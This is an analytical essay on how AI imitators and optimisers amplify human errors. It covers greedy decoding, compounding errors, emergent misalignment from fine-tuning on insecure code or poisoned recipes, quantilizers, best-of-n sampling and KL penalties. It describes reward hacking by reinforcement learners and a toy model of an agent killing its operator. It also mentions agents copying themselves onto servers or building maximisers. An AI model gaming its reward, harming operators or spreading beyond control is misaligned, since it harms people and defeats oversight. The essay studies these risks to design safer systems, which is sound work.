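Low temperature therefore improves safety when slips are rare and independent, with an amplification factor far below 1. But it also removes rare good habits. If one administrator in ten checks the server's name before deleting anything, a greedy imitator never checks, because it always takes the most likely action.

### Errors that most people share

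In the last row of the table, most demonstrators make the same error. A greedy imitator makes it every time, so the amplification factor for an error with a 60% share is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Greedy decoding can also amplify an error that only a minority make. Suppose administrators write the right command in five equivalent ways, each 15% of the time, and type one particular wrong command the other 25% of the time. The wrong command is the most common one, so greedy decoding raises its rate from 25% to 100%.

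Shared errors can cancel nearly all the benefit of low temperature. Suppose 1% of control panels have labels so misleading that 60% of operators choose the wrong switch, and operators slip 0.5% of the time on the other panels. Their overall error rate is about 1.1%. A greedy imitator removes every slip on the good panels but always chooses the wrong switch on the misleading ones, so its error rate is 1%. The errors it removes are also the ones a colleague could more easily spot, since most people would have acted differently.

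*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance of meeting a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Even a weak correlation between voters reduces the value of extra votes. If the correlation is 0.1, the result of a thousand votes is no steadier than that of about ten independent ones.

Language models in 2026 share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Guo and colleagues found a similar result with bugs, where choosing the completion most similar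 to the others left the share of correct lines at about half. Models trained on much the same text may share more errors than people do, so these figures don't apply directly to a group of human demonstrators.

Routine violations are the clearest example of human errors that an imitator would copy, because they are habits that colleagues share. If 60% of pilots go through a checklist from memory, a greedy imitator, which always picks the most common action, will do so every time.

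### Errors that build on one another

An imitator's actions affect what happens next, so one error can put it in a situation that its demonstrators never faced. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting harm can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In situations that the demonstrator meets, the imitator departs from what the demonstrator would do with probability ε per step. (This is a failure to copy, so it comes on top of any human errors.) The chance that the first departure happens at a given step is at most ε. If it happens at step *t*, then in the worst case all the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps go wrong. Adding up over the steps gives

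$$\text{extra cost} \le \varepsilon\,[\,T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\,] = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

An imitator that runs 200 commands a day with ε = 0.001 would spoil an average of 0.2 commands a day if each departure spoiled only one. The bound allows an average of about 20. In the worst case, nothing goes wrong on 82% of days, but on the others the imitator, for example, opens a session on the wrong server and runs every later command there.

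Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the quadratic growth can occur. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a task in which one wrong item makes all the later ones wrong until a second error reverses the first. With ε = 0.001 and 200 items, the formula gives about 18 mistakes.

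The remedy is to train the imitator on the situations its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues call their method DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". Engineers train a first imitator on ordinary demonstrations and let it act. The demonstrator then labels each situation the imitator reached with the action he or she would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the imitator, and repeat.

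Now ε can refer to the situations that the imitator actually meets. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Start with the demonstrator doing the whole task and hand over one step at a time to the imitator. Each handover adds at most *u*ε to the expected cost, so after *T* handovers

$$\text{extra cost} \le u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

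If the demonstrator can always recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*ε. If no one can recover, as after deleting a database that has no backup, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again. Corrective training therefore helps most with errors that people can undo, while a dangerous action may do its full harm the first time.

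The theory has improved since 2010. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors compound less severely when the imitator chooses from a list of separate actions, such as commands or tokens. Foster and his co-authors showed in 2024 that a different training objective can remove the penalty for long tasks altogether. However, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and the forces in a robot's arm do, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this.

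### Why imitators may not know how to recover

People limit the damage from their slips by noticing and correcting them, and an exact imitator would do the same. But a model can learn to correct slips only if its training data include examples of people doing so, and skilled people seldom need to. An administrator who types 50,000 commands a year and slips once in 1,000 leaves about 50 examples of corrections each year, while one who slips once in 100,000 leaves about one every two years.

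The examples may also be of the wrong kind, because they show people correcting human slips, whereas the imitator's failures to copy can lead to situations that no person would have caused. Its own errors then become part of its input. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted a single potential bug in code given to the model CodeGen, and the model's success rate on tests fell by more than half. Part of the fall came from the model having to notice the bug and work around it, but an imitator that has just made an error faces the same task.

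A safeguard can make an imitator behave less like the humans it copies if engineers add it only after training. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) studies imitators of human drivers that have a safety layer, which replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. If the layer is present during training, the imitation error grows in proportion to the length of the task. If engineers add it afterwards, the error can grow with the square of the length, because the layer may push the imitator into situations from which it never learned to recover. The layer blocks unsafe actions in both cases. An imitator of administrators might similarly fail to respond sensibly after a filter refuses its deletion command, because the log it learned from contains no such refusals.

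DAgger fills the gap by letting the imitator make mistakes during training, which requires a setting where those mistakes are harmless. Cohen and colleagues note that all the earlier formal work assumed an environment that restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. That assumption suits a test server, which engineers can rebuild as often as they like, but not a company's relationship with an important client.

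### Errors that spread to other behaviour

In all these cases, the harm begins with an error in the task itself. Since 2025, researchers have found that training a model on one kind of fault can also produce quite different misbehaviour that appears nowhere in the data.

In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished language models, training them further on a small dataset of programming answers. The answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The resulting models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. An amplification factor can't describe it, because the factor is the ratio of the model's rate to the demonstrators' rate, and the demonstrators' rate of these behaviors is zero.

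In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture and asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

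The result changed when the researchers told the models to write each answer as a string of Python code, which made the questions look more like the training data. Misaligned answers then appeared even when just 5% of the training data was insecure code. At 20%, they made up 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's. Raising the share of insecure code to 90% increased GPT-4o's figure to only 25%, and GPT-4.1's to 43%.

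In a second experiment, all the fish recipes contained poison and all the other recipes were harmless. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 9% of its answers were misaligned. Testers who ask only the standard questions would conclude that the mixing had solved the problem. The chess model with a clock had also learned when to make errors, but it reproduced the players' errors, whereas these models did things that none of their training examples showed.

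The researchers put the faults in these datasets deliberately, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial. Typical sets, such as those in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), contain 6,000 examples of insecure code or 5,000 of bad medical advice. Ordinary human work has far fewer faults. Even the 5% mixture has a fault rate 50 times the usual human rate of one error in 1,000 simple actions, and 5,000 times the reliability engineers' lower limit of one in 100,000.

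Human error rates exceed 5% in some work, such as the transport of fuel assemblies in German nuclear plants, where staff made an error one time in seven. But the kind of fault probably matters as well as the number. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, the fine-tuned models passed the standard tests, although Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the questions resembled those requests. Writing a security hole on request is weaker evidence about a person's character than slipping one in without warning. An honest slip is also weak evidence, so models may generalize from such slips less than these experiments suggest. Routine violations are the more worrying part of a human log because they are deliberate and, in some jobs, much more common than slips, but neither experiment tested them.

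## Selecting the best-scoring human-like actions

Designers who want a system to do better work than its demonstrators could use a quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction *q* of the base distribution. But some dangerous habits score well too. An administrator who skips a backup gets the site running sooner, so a system that selects for speed will skip backups more often than the people it learned from.

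A system that always took the best-scoring action might skip them every time. A quantilizer can amplify any one habit only to a limited degree.

### How a quantilizer chooses

In Carey's definition, the system ranks the possible actions by score and works down from the top, adding up their probabilities under the base distribution *D* until the total reaches *q*. If the last action would take the total past *q*, the system counts only enough of its probability to reach *q*. It then picks one of these actions at random, each with a chance equal to its counted probability divided by *q*.

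For example, suppose an administrator finds that a standby database has stopped copying from the primary. The table gives invented probabilities for four responses and shows what a quantilizer with *q* = 10% does with them.

| Response | Score | Base probability | Part within the top 10% | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a one-line repair | 9 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Raise the connection limit and retry | 8 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
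| Empty the standby and copy everything again | 6 | 60% | 3% | 30% |
| Ask a colleague | 3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

With *q* = 1, the quantilizer is a pure imitator. As *q* approaches zero, its choice converges to the best-scoring action that demonstrators ever take. It never takes an action with a base probability of zero, however high its score.

The table also contains the proof of the central property. An action that counts in full has its probability divided by *q*, an action that counts in part gets less than that, and the rest get nothing. So if *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action. Now let *c*(*a*) be any harm that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

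$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The sum on the right is the expected harm when the demonstrators act. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore does, on average, at most 10 times as much hidden harm as they do. This bound holds even if designers don't know what the harm is or which actions cause it. If *c* is 1 for dangerous actions and 0 for all others, the probability of a dangerous action is at most *p*/*q*.

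*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has inspected the apples. Picking at random from the best-looking 1% is up to 100 times riskier, but still safe if the heap is large enough.

### What the performance guarantee assumes

A limit on hidden harm doesn't show that the system does well overall. Carey splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward *U*, which the system can calculate, and an implicit reward *I*, which it can't. The guarantee has two conditions. The demonstrators' average implicit reward must be at least −*k*, so they may do some hidden harm but not much. And no action may have an implicit reward above some limit *c*. Then

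$$E_Q[U + I] \;\ge\; E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

This follows from the inequality for hidden harm. The quantity *c* − *I* is never negative, and its average under the demonstrators is at most *c* + *k*, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (*c* + *k*)/*q*. Rearranging gives the result.

If the score leaves out only harms, *c* is zero and the last term disappears. Suppose the demonstrators' hidden harm averages 10 cents per command, the top 10% of commands earn $3 more than average, and the top 1% earn $5 more. Relative to the average explicit reward, the guarantee is $3 − $1 = $2 for the top 10%, $5 − $10 = −$5 for the top 1%, and −$0.10 for pure imitation. The top 10% is therefore the best of the three choices.

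Taylor proved that under these conditions no other kind of strategy has a better guarantee. If a strategy takes some action 1/*q* times as often as the demonstrators do, and raises no action's frequency by more than that factor, then in the worst case all the hidden harm comes from that action and the strategy does as much harm as a quantilizer could. But the quantilizer earns at least as much explicit reward, because it takes the best-scoring actions 1/*q* times as often as the demonstrators do and never takes the others. A strategy that sometimes takes an action that the demonstrators never take has no guarantee. Carey points out that this is true of some common hybrids of imitation and reward-seeking, because they add the two objectives together and then settle on a single action.

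The upper limit on implicit reward, *c*, matters even when the demonstrators look harmless on average (*k* = 0). Suppose 90% of administrators check the server's name before a deletion, which is slow but has a hidden benefit of 1, and the other 10% don't check, which has a hidden loss of 9. The average is zero. A quantilizer that scores actions by speed and uses *q* = 10% copies only the administrators who don't check, so it loses 9 every time. The formula with *c* = 1 gives exactly this loss.

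If hidden benefits could be arbitrarily large, they could offset arbitrarily large harms in the demonstrators' average, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey proves that pure imitation is then the only strategy with any guarantee. If harms have a limit and benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or outright maximisation. The cap of *p*/*q* on the probability of a dangerous action still holds in all these cases, because one action's safety can't offset another's danger when calculating that probability.

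### The exact amplification factor

The factor 1/*q* is a worst case. The actual factor depends on how dangerous actions score. The quantilizer's probability of a dangerous action is the share of the top fraction that is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, this share is *p* × P(top *q* | dangerous)/*q*, where P(top *q* | dangerous) is the chance that a dangerous action by a demonstrator scores in the top fraction. Dividing by *p* gives

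$$A = \frac{P(\text{top } q \mid \text{dangerous})}{q}$$

| How danger relates to the score | Dangerous actions in the top 1% | *A* for *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | almost none | near 0 |
| Unrelated | 1% | 1 |
| Raises it somewhat | 20% | 20 |
| Puts all dangerous actions at the top | 100% | 100 |

Using a good score to select among human-like actions makes a system safer than the people it imitates. If the score accounts for which database server is live, a deletion on the wrong server ranks at the bottom, so the quantilizer never does it.

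A score based only on the text of the command ranks the wrong deletion and the right one almost equally. If emptying the standby is among the best responses, both commands may become 1/*q* times as likely. The wrong command would still account for one in 1,000 of these deletions, but there would be many more deletions.

Routine violations are worse, because a score for speed or cost rewards the time and trouble they save. Mistakes can score well too, because a plan that looks good to the person who made it may also get a high score from a model trained on people's judgements.

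When dangerous actions are more common than *q*, they can't all fit in the top fraction, so *A* cannot exceed 1/*p*. A shortcut that 60% of staff take can become at most 1.7 times as common, the same limit as for an imitator that always takes the most likely action.

### Putting measured rates into the bound

The table gives *p*/*q*, the highest possible probability of a dangerous action per choice. The last column assumes that every choice has this maximum probability and that the choices are independent.

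| Demonstrators' rate, *p* | *q* = 10% | *q* = 1% | *q* = 0.1% | Chance of at least one in 1,000 choices at *q* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 100% |

The middle row uses the lowest error rate that reliability analysts normally accept, and the last row uses their usual rate for simple actions. With *q* = 0.1%, the last row sets no useful limit, because a probability is never above 1. Most errors are not dangerous, so the true *p* should be well below these rates in most jobs. But a designer who has error rates and no evidence about how many errors are dangerous can't justify a *q* of 0.1%.

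A designer can also choose *q* by starting from the acceptable risk. If *p* is one in a million and the company tolerates one dangerous command in 100,000, then *q* must be at least 10%. The fleet of agents described earlier needed a rate of about three in a trillion, which the bound cannot guarantee for any *q*, even 100% (pure imitation).

Making the selection ten times stricter multiplies the worst-case risk by ten, but each such step improves the average score by less than the one before. If scores follow a bell curve, the average action in the top 10% scores 1.75 standard deviations above the overall average, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%.

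### Choosing *q*

If *q* is too large, most of the selected actions are mediocre, and if it is too small, nearly all of them may be dangerous actions that happen to score well. If only harmful actions score well, no value of *q* helps, and the designers need a better way to score actions.

It can be hard to notice that *q* is too small. *Embedded Agency* describes *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance while risk increases, "until (possibly sudden) failure". Suppose one action in 10,000 is a dangerous shortcut that outscores everything else. The shortcut makes up 1% of the system's choices at *q* = 1%, 10% at *q* = 0.1%, and all of them at *q* = 0.01%. The average score rises as *q* falls, so a team that watches only the score will keep lowering *q*.

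A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, a short introduction to the idea, suggested skipping the top and sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. The cap is the same as for the top 10%, since both ranges contain a tenth of the base distribution. Skipping the top removes the shortcut in the last example, but it also removes the best safe actions. Another commenter doubted that this would help much, because they expected the lower range to contain bad actions too in most cases.

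Designers can sometimes change the task instead. If a company gives its agent a tested recovery script that nearly always works, there are many safe ways to score well, and the system can find them with a fairly large *q*. Capping the score at "service restored" also helps, because the system then gains nothing from more extreme measures.

### Whole plans and single steps

A job usually takes many commands, so designers have to decide whether the system selects among complete plans or at each step. If it generates complete plans of *T* steps and selects among those, no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. If it selects at each step, the factors multiply, and a particular sequence can become up to (1/*q*)^*T* times as likely. With *q* = 10% and ten steps, the sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely.

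Whether a quantilizer selects single actions or combinations of actions matters most when harm comes from a combination. Suppose one administrator in 100 would turn off the backups to free up capacity, and one in 100 would purge old files. Either action can be undone, but doing both may lose data for good. If the two choices are independent, one administrator in 10,000 would do both. If both actions score best, a quantilizer that picks from the top-scoring 1% of human actions at each step does both every time. One that picks from the top-scoring 1% of pairs of actions does both at most once in 100 times.

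Selecting step by step is much less dangerous if each step's harm depends only on that step and the system stays in situations like the demonstrators'. Expected harms then add up, so the expected number of dangerous actions is at most *Tp*/*q*. But it would be reckless to assume that these conditions always hold. For example, a stock-trading agent could choose each minute between buying and selling one share, with both equally common among people. Selection can at most double the probability of any single trade, but a million trades can encode any million-bit program, which another computer might run.

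Designers are still tempted to select at each step, because it improves performance far more than selecting whole plans. Suppose a plan has 100 steps whose scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Selecting from the top 10% at each step raises the plan's total score by an average of 175 standard deviations of a single step's score. Selecting from the top 10% of whole plans raises it by 17.5, because good and bad steps within a plan mostly cancel out.

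Vanessa Kosoy, whose 2018 posts LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists, extended the theory to repeated decisions. Her setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states and actions and known probabilities of moving from one state to another. She assumes that the hidden penalty at any moment depends only on the current state. The system should then choose the policy π that maximises

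$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s) \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *Z*_π(*s*) is the share of time the system spends in that state, with later moments counting for less. *Z*_σ(*s*) is the same share for the demonstrators, and η is the largest average hidden penalty they could be incurring. The second term corresponds to *k*/*q* in Carey's formula, with the largest ratio of time shares replacing 1/*q*.

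The ratio doesn't compound with each step. If administrators have the backups off for one minute in 10,000 and the system has them off for one in 100, the ratio for that state is 100, however long the system runs. Kosoy also showed that a computer can find the best policy about as easily as in ordinary planning. But the list of states has to include whatever makes a combination dangerous. If it leaves out whether the backups are on, the harm of a purge depends on the system's history and the guarantee no longer applies. Real servers also have far too many states to list, and nobody knows the transition probabilities.

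Long tasks are also risky when a dangerous action makes all the later steps easier. In *The murderous shortcut*, a 2024 toy model by Thomas Kwa, an agent builds a tower of *N* bricks beside a human operator. At each step the agent places a normal brick (probability 1/4), places a wobbly brick (probability 1/4), does nothing, or kills the operator while placing a normal brick. Safety training has reduced the probability of killing to 10⁻²⁰ per step. Kwa then considers only the runs in which the agent finishes the tower, a selection similar to a quantilizer's.

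If both kinds of brick are acceptable, killing the operator brings no lasting advantage, and a killing remains unlikely until *N* is near 10²⁰. In the other version, a clumsy operator knocks over any tower containing a wobbly brick. Killing the operator makes wobbly bricks usable from then on, so the odds that a successful run includes a killing roughly double with each extra brick, reaching about 1,500 to 1 at 75 bricks.

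This doesn't contradict the quantilizer bound. A random run finishes the 75-brick tower only about once in 10⁴² attempts, so *q* is about 10⁻⁴² and *p*/*q* is far above 1. The model is deliberately crude, but real agents could gain a similar lasting advantage, for example by copying themselves onto other servers.

### Useful plans may be as rare as disasters

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the imitator it samples from to the same extent that it is more powerful. A single sample from a model of human behaviour is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry.

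Suppose demonstrators produce a successful plan with probability *u* and a dangerous one with probability *p*. The quantilizer's chance of success is at most *u*/*q*, so to succeed at least half the time it needs a *q* of 2*u* or less. The cap on dangerous plans, *p*/*q*, is then at least *p*/(2*u*). This is 50% if dangerous plans are as rare as successful ones, but it can be as low as one in 2,000 if they are 1,000 times rarer. The cap for an ambitious task therefore depends on how *p* compares with *u*, and nobody has measured either for tasks that people have never managed.

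One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that simply maximise a score, not to make imitators safer. They are meant for tasks where people already behave safely and a little selection is enough. That seems right, and it limits quantilizers to tasks that a good human performs well fairly often. Restoring a database qualifies, but curing a disease probably doesn't.

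A system that only has to do well enough might build a second system that maximises. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no reason to keep the same safeguard when it modifies itself or builds new agents. Both points are consistent with the bound, which caps the probability of building a maximiser at *p*/*q*, as it does for any other dangerous action. But engineers already write programs that maximise things, so *p* may not be tiny here.

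### When people are nearly predictable

A quantilizer needs some variety in the actions it selects from. If a model can predict almost exactly what an administrator will type, the other actions in its distribution may be mostly errors.

Suppose administrators type the standard command 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of their commands score higher. Half of these are real improvements, and half are errors that the score overrates. At *q* = 10%, these deviations make up only 1% of the system's choices, so it hardly differs from an imitator. At *q* = 0.1%, they make up all of its choices. Half of the system's commands are then errors, though the administrators made such errors only once in 2,000 commands.

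A possible reply is that people often fail to do something because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. Designers could broaden the distribution of actions by asking what the person would have done if the options had come in a different order or if they had had a different idea in mind. They could also pool the actions of many administrators. Both methods should add sensible alternatives, but some changes of circumstance make decisions worse, and pooling adds the habits of careless staff as well as those of experts.

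The selection also favours rare actions, whose probabilities an imitator learns least accurately. If a model assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to an action that people take once in a million times, the quantilizer multiplies the model's figure, so the cap relative to real people is ten times higher. Jermyn adds that a language model's rarest outputs may not imitate ordinary people at all. With enough samples, the model may imitate a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant biologist. *Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. The theorems assume such a distribution, so they can't be used to answer the question.

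### Carey's experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games. In each game, Carey gave the quantilizer only a proxy reward but measured its performance by the true reward.

| Game | Recorded human games | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward |
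| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by proxy reward and trained a behavioural cloning model on the best-scoring fraction *q*, with *q* between 0.01 and 0.5. This method selects whole games instead of single moves. Carey compared the quantilizers with a clone of all the recorded games and a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy.

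The reinforcement learners exploited the proxy reward in all three cases. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers did better on the true reward than the reinforcement learners.

The results were mixed against plain imitation, although the abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with larger *q* did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey notes that these results are the opposite of what the theory suggests, since only Video Pinball satisfied the condition that implicit reward has an upper limit.

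Two features of the data may explain the pattern. Among the human players of Hopper, leaning forward was correlated with good performance, so selecting games by their proxy score favored the better games. The proxy failed only for the learner that raised the score beyond anything people reached. Hopper also had the most data. The top 1% was about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, and four games are very few to train a neural network on.

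The experiments support the claim that staying close to human behaviour prevents gross gaming of a score. They provide no evidence about rare disasters, because a few thousand recorded games would almost certainly not include something people do one time in a million.

### Best-of-*n* sampling

LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design engineers could build. Google DeepMind's plan for safe development, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists it among designs that could prevent a system from gaming its reward even when developers fail to detect the bad behaviour. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* outlined how to build one from a trusted language model. Engineers would draw many samples, score them to find the cutoff for the top fraction, and then keep sampling until an output beats the cutoff. The commenter thought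 that drawing *n* samples and taking the best would be almost as good.

That simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, is in common use. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived its exact probabilities. If no two outputs have the same score, let *F* be the probability that one random sample scores no higher than a given output, and *F*⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of *n* samples is that output with probability

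$$F^n - (F^-)^n \;\le\; n\,(F - F^-)$$

The difference *F* − *F*⁻ is the output's probability under the base distribution, so best-of-*n* makes no output more than *n* times as likely. A quantilizer has the same kind of limit, 1/*q*, but best-of-*n* has a more gradual cutoff. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% multiplies the probability of each output in the top 1% by 100 and never chooses the rest. Best-of-100 multiplies the probability of a rare output by 100 if it is at the very top, by about 37 if it is at the 99th percentile and by about 0.6 if it is at the 95th. About 37% of the outputs that best-of-100 chooses come from below the top 1%.

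Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of *n* samples beats a single sample at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. Going from nine samples to 99 raises this limit from 90% to 99%, but it also makes the cap on the probability of dangerous outputs 11 times higher. They mention a variant that picks the best block of text at each stage instead of the best complete answer. It generally achieves a similar balance of reward and distance from the base model with a tenth as many samples, but the increases in risk it allows can multiply from block to block, as with a quantilizer that selects at every step.

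When the score is imperfect, performance commonly rises with *n* and then falls, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, more selection further distorts the model's output without increasing true reward.

A safety filter may not stop a system from selecting unsafe answers. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that sample *N* answers, discard those that a safety model rejects and return the best-scoring one left. If each sampled answer has probability ε of being unsafe and getting past the filter, and such answers outscore all the safe ones, the system returns an unsafe answer with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*. For ε = 1%, this is 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500. Even if ε is tiny, the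 probability approaches 1 as *N* grows, provided that unsafe answers dominate among the very highest scores. In the paper's experiments with language models, the risk rose with *N* mainly because the unsafe answers became more likely to outrank every safe one.

Wachi and colleagues show that the risk stays limited for any *N* if the system stays close to the distribution of filtered answers. They measure closeness by *C*, the average of how many times likelier the system's outputs are than under that distribution. If a fraction κ of the filtered answers is unsafe, the system's probability of an unsafe answer is at most

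$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

This guarantee is much weaker for rare dangers than a cap on each output. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% has a *C* of 100. If one filtered answer in a million is unsafe, the formula allows about one unsafe answer in 100, while the quantilizer's cap allows one in 10,000.

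## Penalising distance from a human-like model

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually limit the KL divergence from the base model instead. Because this divergence is an average, a system can make a rare dangerous action far more common and stay within the limit.

### Penalties and budgets

With a penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises

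$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *r* is the reward, π₀ is the base model and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each action by *e*^(*r*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one action's reward is Δ higher than another's, the odds of choosing it over the other rise by a factor of *e*^(Δ/β) relative to the base model.

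Suppose a dangerous shortcut has a base probability of one in a million and earns one point more than every other action. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 2.2%. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to *e*²⁰ and the probability to 99.8%.

With a budget, the system earns as much reward as it can within a fixed limit on the divergence. In practice, developers often combine the two methods. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

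For a language model, the divergence of a whole conversation is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Even a limit as low as 0.01 nats per token therefore allows 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

### How far a budget can raise a rare event

Suppose dangerous actions have a total base probability *p*, and the system raises it to *x*. The cheapest way is to multiply the probability of every dangerous action by *x*/*p* and that of every other action by (1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*). Treating actions within either group unevenly would add divergence without changing *x*. The system can therefore reach *x* with a budget of *b* nats only if

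$$x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p} \;\le\; b$$

When *x* is 1, the left side is ln(1/*p*). If *p* is one in a million, this is 13.8, so a budget of 14 nats allows the system to take a dangerous action every time. For a budget of 10 nats, consider *x* = 0.76. The first term is 0.76 × ln 760,000, or 10.29, and the second is −0.34, for a total of 9.95. This is just under the budget, and the exact limit is slightly higher, at 76.3%.

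The table compares the highest probabilities that two KL budgets allow with the cap for a quantilizer. The quantilizer samples from the top *e*⁻¹⁰ of actions, or about one in 22,000. It makes each of these actions about 22,000 times as likely, so it also stays within a KL budget of 10 nats.

| Base probability, *p* | KL budget of 1 nat | KL budget of 10 nats | Quantilizer with *q* = *e*⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
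| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% | 90% | 22% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 76% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 5.9% | 52% | 0.002% |
| 3 in 1 trillion | 4.5% | 40% | 0.000007% |

The last row is the rate that the fleet of AI agents needed. It is more than 300,000 times lower than one in a million, but it only reduces the maximum probability allowed by 10 nats from 76% to 40%. The quantilizer's cap, by contrast, falls in proportion to *p*.

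Even a tight limit on the KL divergence from the human-like model permits a large increase in the probability of a dangerous action. Raising that probability from one in a million to 1% multiplies it by 10,000 but adds only 0.08 nats to the divergence. The divergence is an average of log probability ratios, and this action's large ratio has little effect on the average because the system takes the action so seldom. For an administrator who types 50,000 commands a year, the same change would raise the rate from one dangerous command every 20 years to 500 a year.

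Designers can also start with an acceptable risk and calculate the base probability it requires. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of a dangerous action with a budget of 10 nats, they would need a base probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁷, which no test could establish. For the quantilizer, a base probability of one in 2.2 million would be enough. Planners who don't fully trust their probabilities make similar conversions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, cites a proof by Hu and Hong that keeping a failure rate below some level for every distribution within a given KL divergence of a central one is equivalent to keeping it below a stricter level for the central distribution alone.

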